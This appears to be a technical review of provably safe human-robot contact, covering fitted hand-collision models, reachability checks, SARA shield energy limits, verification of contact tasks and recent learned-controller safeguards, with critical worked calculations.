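The full equations of a six-joint arm are nonlinear. Liu and Althoff avoid most of this difficulty with an impedance controller, which sets the motor torques so that the tip of the arm behaves like a mass tied to a moving target by a spring and a damper. If x_r is the position of the tip, x_d the target and f the force on the hand, then

m_r(ẍ_r − ẍ_d) + d_r(ẋ_r − ẋ_d) + k_r(x_r − x_d) = −f.

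They chose a mass m_r of 5 kg, a damping d_r of 50 N·s/m and a stiffness k_r of 150 N/m.

A free hand is a second mass, m_h, at position x_h. During contact the skin moves with the robot, and the tissue between skin and hand acts as another spring and damper:

f = k_h(x_r − x_h) + d_h(ẋ_r − ẋ_h),  m_h·ẍ_h = f.

A clamped hand can't move, so x_h stays at zero and the force is simply

f = k_h·x_r + d_h·ẋ_r.

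Both models add bounded disturbances to the motion and a bounded error v to the force f, giving a predicted force of f + v. The equations are linear, so their reachable sets are quick to compute. They describe only one dimension. To cover all directions in space, the program replaces each three-dimensional set with the interval from −r to r, where r is the length of the set's longest vector. A three-dimensional model would be less conservative, but the free-hand version would have twelve state variables instead of four, and many more parameters to identify.

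### Fitting the models to real collisions

Liu and Althoff identified the free-hand model from 43 collisions, in which different parts of a hand met the robot from random directions. For the clamped model, they used 41 collisions at various speeds between the robot and a hand resting on a table. They used the nested search for grey-box models to find the hand's mass, damping and stiffness, with uncertainties just large enough to enclose every measured force.

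| | Free hand | Clamped hand |
|---|---|---|
| Mass m_h | 0.29 kg | – |
| Stiffness k_h | 5.4 N/mm | 29.9 N/mm |
| Damping d_h | 55 N·s/m | 719 N·s/m |
| Force error v | −79 to 85 N | −70 to 38 N |
| Time checked after impact | 0.06 s | 0.5 s |

These values describe tissue poorly. For example, the free hand's stiffness is less than a tenth of the ISO value of 75 N/mm. Liu and Althoff explain that the reachable sets became smaller when the spring and damper represented only the slow part of an impact and the force error covered the fast part.

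An error of 85 N is large compared with the transient limit of 220 N. By our calculation, the force in the fitted models is greatest at first touch, where it equals the error plus the damping times the closing speed. If a free hand approaches at 2 m/s, the robot may therefore move at no more than 0.45 m/s. Without the error, it could move at 2 m/s. The clamped model allows only 0.25 m/s. Since the program checks both models whenever it predicts a possible contact, the clamped limit applies even in open space, where nothing could trap the hand.

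The data behind the clamped model all come from Liu, the first author, and he and Althoff kept the number of tests small for safety reasons. Their wording may mean that he was also the only participant in the free collisions. Even if we count only the two ends of the force interval as calibrated parameters, the coverage formula for identified models guarantees an expected coverage of 1 − 2/42, or 95%, for another clamped collision of the same kind. This guarantee does not extend to another person's hand, which may be heavier, stiffer or braced.

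### The check before every motion

The program takes the next short piece of the planned motion and appends a fail-safe manoeuvre, which here means braking to a standstill along the same path. It then does the following:

1. It predicts all the space that the robot and the hand could occupy until the robot has stopped. The hand may move at up to 2 m/s in any direction.
2. If the two spaces can't overlap, it accepts the motion. Otherwise it finds the earliest possible time of contact, t_c.
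3. It assumes that a collision may happen at any time from t_c on, at any speed the robot may have by then, and computes the reachable forces for a free and a clamped hand.
4. It accepts the motion if neither model's force exceeds the transient limit and the force on a clamped hand settles below the quasi-static limit.

If the program accepts the motion, the robot executes the first piece and stores the manoeuvre. If it rejects the motion, the robot executes the manoeuvre it stored one step earlier, which the program has already proved safe. A robot that starts at rest therefore always has a proven way to stop. While the robot brakes, the program keeps searching for a way back to the original motion that it can prove safe to the same standard.

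Suppose the arm moves towards a hand at 1 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and plans in steps of 10 milliseconds. It needs 0.21 seconds and 0.11 metres to stop, and the hand can travel 0.42 metres in that time. If the arm and hand are more than 0.53 metres apart, they cannot touch before the arm stops. If they are 0.43 metres apart, they could first meet when the arm has slowed to 0.24 m/s. If we ignore sensor and tracking errors, the fitted models then predict at most 208 N for either kind of contact, and the program accepts the motion. One step later, the gap may be only 0.40 metres. The arm could then still be moving at 0.30 m/s when they meet, and the force on a clamped hand could reach 256 N, so the program rejects the motion and the arm starts to brake.

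### The experiment

Liu and Althoff set the quasi-static limit to 140 N and the transient limit to 220 N, which is stricter than ISO's 280 N for a hand. The robot moved between two positions three times while a motion-capture system tracked the person's hand. The person first stayed out of the way, then put a hand in the robot's path without touching it, and finally hit the robot. They list hand speeds between 1.72 and 1.92 m/s, close to the assumed maximum.

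In the first run, the robot moved at full speed, although the person was less than a metre away. In the second, it slowed down when the predicted force reached the transient limit and later sped up again. In the third, the measured force never exceeded the predicted maximum. When Liu and Althoff turned off the tracking, the program had to treat a collision as possible at any time, so the robot always moved slowly, even when nobody was near.

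This demonstration involved only a few collisions, so it shows that the method runs on a real robot but adds little statistical evidence. It also hardly tested the quasi-static limit, because with a virtual spring of 150 N/m, a target 10 cm beyond a clamped hand adds only 15 N of sustained force.

The fitted errors include the robot's tracking errors, so the models hold only for the impedance controller used in the collisions. A stiffer virtual spring, for example, would require new tests. Liu and Althoff propose identifying the robot and the hand separately and coupling the two models in the program. That would spare volunteers many collisions, because a new robot or controller could reuse the existing hand model.

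### A verified layer around a neural network

The robot in this experiment followed a fixed path, but the check doesn't depend on where the path comes from. A neural network could propose the next target, and the program would accept it or replace it with the stored manoeuvre. The network would then need no safety proof of its own, and engineers could retrain it without repeating the proof. But the network may choose only the target x_d. If it set the motor torques directly, it would bypass the impedance controller, and the force prediction would no longer apply.

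The verified layer's main advantage over verifying the network itself is a much smaller problem. A direct proof has to cover every starting state and run the network again in each control period. The verified layer looks ahead only a fraction of a second from the robot's current state and never analyses the network, so its task is no harder for a policy with 7 billion parameters than for one with a thousand. Both approaches depend on the same contact model, bound on the person's speed and trust in the sensors, so weaknesses in these assumptions are no reason to prefer a direct proof.

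A direct proof can show that the robot reaches its goal, which a safety layer can't do because the robot stands still if the network keeps outputting unsafe motions. The layer also needs a safe state that the robot can always reach, and for a humanoid that can't be a standstill. A network trained with this layer in place could also learn to rely on it and constantly keep the robot close to the force limits, where any error in the contact model matters most.

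For an arm bolted to a table, these drawbacks seem clearly acceptable, since no current tool can verify the large networks people want to use.

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), Thumm and Althoff put such a layer, which they call a shield, around a reinforcement-learning agent. The shield turns each of the agent's actions into a set of goal states and steers the robot towards it. It checks safety at every time step rather than once per action, so it doesn't have to rule out an action from the start because it would become unsafe halfway through. This first version made sure the robot had stopped before anyone could touch it.

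### A shield that allows contact

In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) extended the shield to permit low-energy contact. They criticise Liu and Althoff's method because it covers only the tip of the arm and needs contact measurements from a wide range of participants for each new robot and body part. Their method, SARA shield, limits the kinetic energy of each robot link that could touch someone, so it needs no fitted model of the hand.

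SARA shield also works out whether a body part could be clamped. Clamping by the surroundings is possible only if three things are true at once:

- The body part can reach a fixed object, such as a table.
- The gap between the robot and the object can become smaller than the body part.
- Some point on the robot may be moving towards the object's surface.

If the program can rule out any of them, it treats the contact as free. It makes a similar check for clamping between two robot links. When two hands could be trapped together, it adds their thicknesses and applies the lower of their energy limits. The thicknesses come from the 95th percentile of body measurements, so someone must tell the system when a particularly large person works beside the robot.

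The difference between clamped and free contact matters most for sharp tools. For a sharp edge against a hand, the limit is 0.02 joules if the hand is clamped and 0.375 joules if it is free. With an effective mass of 4.26 kg, the value in one of the tests, these limits allow speeds of 0.10 and 0.42 m/s, respectively. Some of the limits are inconsistent. For a free hand, the limit is 2 joules for a wedge but only 0.49 joules for a blunt object, because the wedge limit comes from a study of skin injuries and the blunt-object limit comes from ISO.

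To measure how much work the robot can still do, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stopped robot. They then simulated a pick-and-place robot alongside the recorded people. The table shows how much of its path the robot completed with a blunt tool, compared with a robot without a safeguard.

| Safeguard | Path completed |
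|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact is possible | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The last step from 82.3% to 92.6% is puzzling, since the listed energy limits for blunt tools are the same for clamped and free contact. The improvement over the other safeguards is much larger and doesn't depend on this step. On a real robot, with a person doing the same tasks beside it, SARA shield completed 93.7% of the path, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last moment. The check took 0.4 milliseconds on average, fast enough for a controller that runs 167 times a second. However, the robot followed a programmed path in these tests too, so they don't show how much performance a learned controller would lose.

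People shared the workspace with the moving robot, but the collision tests used instruments in place of people. Thumm and colleagues drove the robot into a force gauge with four tool shapes and settings for five body parts, five times each, and no measurement exceeded its limit. For free contact, the robot hit a pendulum, and they calculated the energy from how high it swung. A pendulum equal to the robot's effective mass receives all the robot's energy in a perfectly elastic collision but only a quarter in a perfectly inelastic one. The researchers suspect that their collisions weren't elastic, so a low swing doesn't prove that the robot's energy was within the limit.

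SARA shield also assumes that people don't move into a harmful contact, and therefore that the closing speed never exceeds the robot's own speed. Liu and Althoff's free-hand model allows for a hand moving towards the robot. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg at 1.6 m/s, the highest speed Thumm and colleagues allow for, carries 0.77 joules by itself, more than the 0.49-joule limit for blunt contact.

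### Contact that switches on and off

Liu and Althoff's force prediction starts at the moment of impact, but a robot that polishes a surface or pushes a part into place makes and breaks contact repeatedly, at uncertain times. If the robot moves at 0.2 m/s and the height of a surface is known to within ±1 mm, impact could occur at any point in a 10-millisecond window. On a surface with a stiffness of 36 N/mm, the earliest possible contact could produce 2 mm more compression and about 70 N more force than the latest. The verification tool therefore has to track both the motions that have already made contact and those that haven't.

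Tang and Althoff (2023), in *Formal Verification of Robotic Contact Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, verify contact tasks using a hybrid automaton with separate modes for motion with and without contact. Their main contribution is a scalable way to compute which states can switch from one mode to the other. The model includes time delays, and they used it to verify an interaction in which a robot may clamp a person, a case they say earlier methods could not handle. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions* (2023) treats switching in general nonlinear systems, for example when a jumping robot's leg leaves the ground.

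Tang and Althoff (2024) identify such a model from measurements in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*. They split each recording wherever the nominal model enters or leaves contact, which lets them calibrate the uncertainty of each mode with a separate linear program. An outer search adjusts the stiffness, the effective mass and the heights at which contact begins and ends.

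In the tests, two three-joint robots struck a wooden board, so no person was involved. A model identified from ten impacts at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s also enclosed all the measurements at three speeds in between. It failed at 0.25 m/s because the harder impact tilted the robot's mounting. After one recording at that speed was added, the new model enclosed the other impacts at 0.25 m/s. One recording from the second robot was almost enough to extend the original model to both robots, but the position left the reachable set by less than 0.2 mm for a twentieth of a second.

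The resulting force prediction was very wide. In the model that covers 0.25 m/s, the force error alone can reach 293 N. The example safety limit is 300 N, so the margin left for the contact itself in a proof with this model could be as little as 7 N.

### Learned controllers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on learned controllers includes few proofs about contact with people. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, covers tasks with sustained contact, where motion and force depend closely on each other. Most of its examples involve objects, such as inserting pegs, grinding surfaces and cutting vegetables, but they also include massaging a person. A shield that brakes on contact would interrupt a massage at the first touch. Liu and Althoff name continuous contact as a possible extension of their method.

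For such tasks, researchers often train the network itself to respond to force. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review, reports that controllers given a force threshold as an input fail less often when contact is very uncertain. These are experimental results about manipulating objects, and they don't guarantee that the robot stays within the threshold. *X-Safe* (2026) instead puts a safeguard around the network to mask unsafe actions. It reports a significantly smaller loss of performance than earlier safeguards, and the same method works on different robot arms.

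*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) also applies the energy limits of SARA shield to a robot deployed in a factory. The robot slows to 70% of its normal speed in a zone where people may be close. Its peak energy there is 0.295 joules, below the 0.49 joules allowed for a hand. This figure was calculated from the robot's trajectories and not tested in contact with a person. The analysis leaves out the head because the robot works below 1.2 metres, although a worker who bends down could easily put their head there. To meet the limit for the head, the robot would have to slow to about 43% of its normal speed.

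All these methods need to know where people are. Motion capture, which both Liu and Althoff and Thumm and colleagues used, is impractical in most workplaces. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses cameras to predict where each joint of the body will be, and surrounds the prediction with a ball whose radius comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses the errors of past predictions to set the size of new ones. Around each limb it then draws a capsule with the radius

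max(r₁, r₂) + r_b,

where r₁ and r₂ are the radii at the limb's two joints and r_b allows for the limb's thickness. SARA shield can use these capsules in place of its own prediction of the person's movement.

The paper also discusses how to bound the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which certification under the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 requires. This may be the hardest part. Liu cites an argument that robots near people need a failure probability below 10⁻⁸, and that learning methods are poorly suited to computing accurate bounds that small. If the radius is the largest past error and the residuals are exchangeable, engineers would need about 100 million independent examples of people moving near the robot to bring the risk for a single prediction down to 10⁻⁸.
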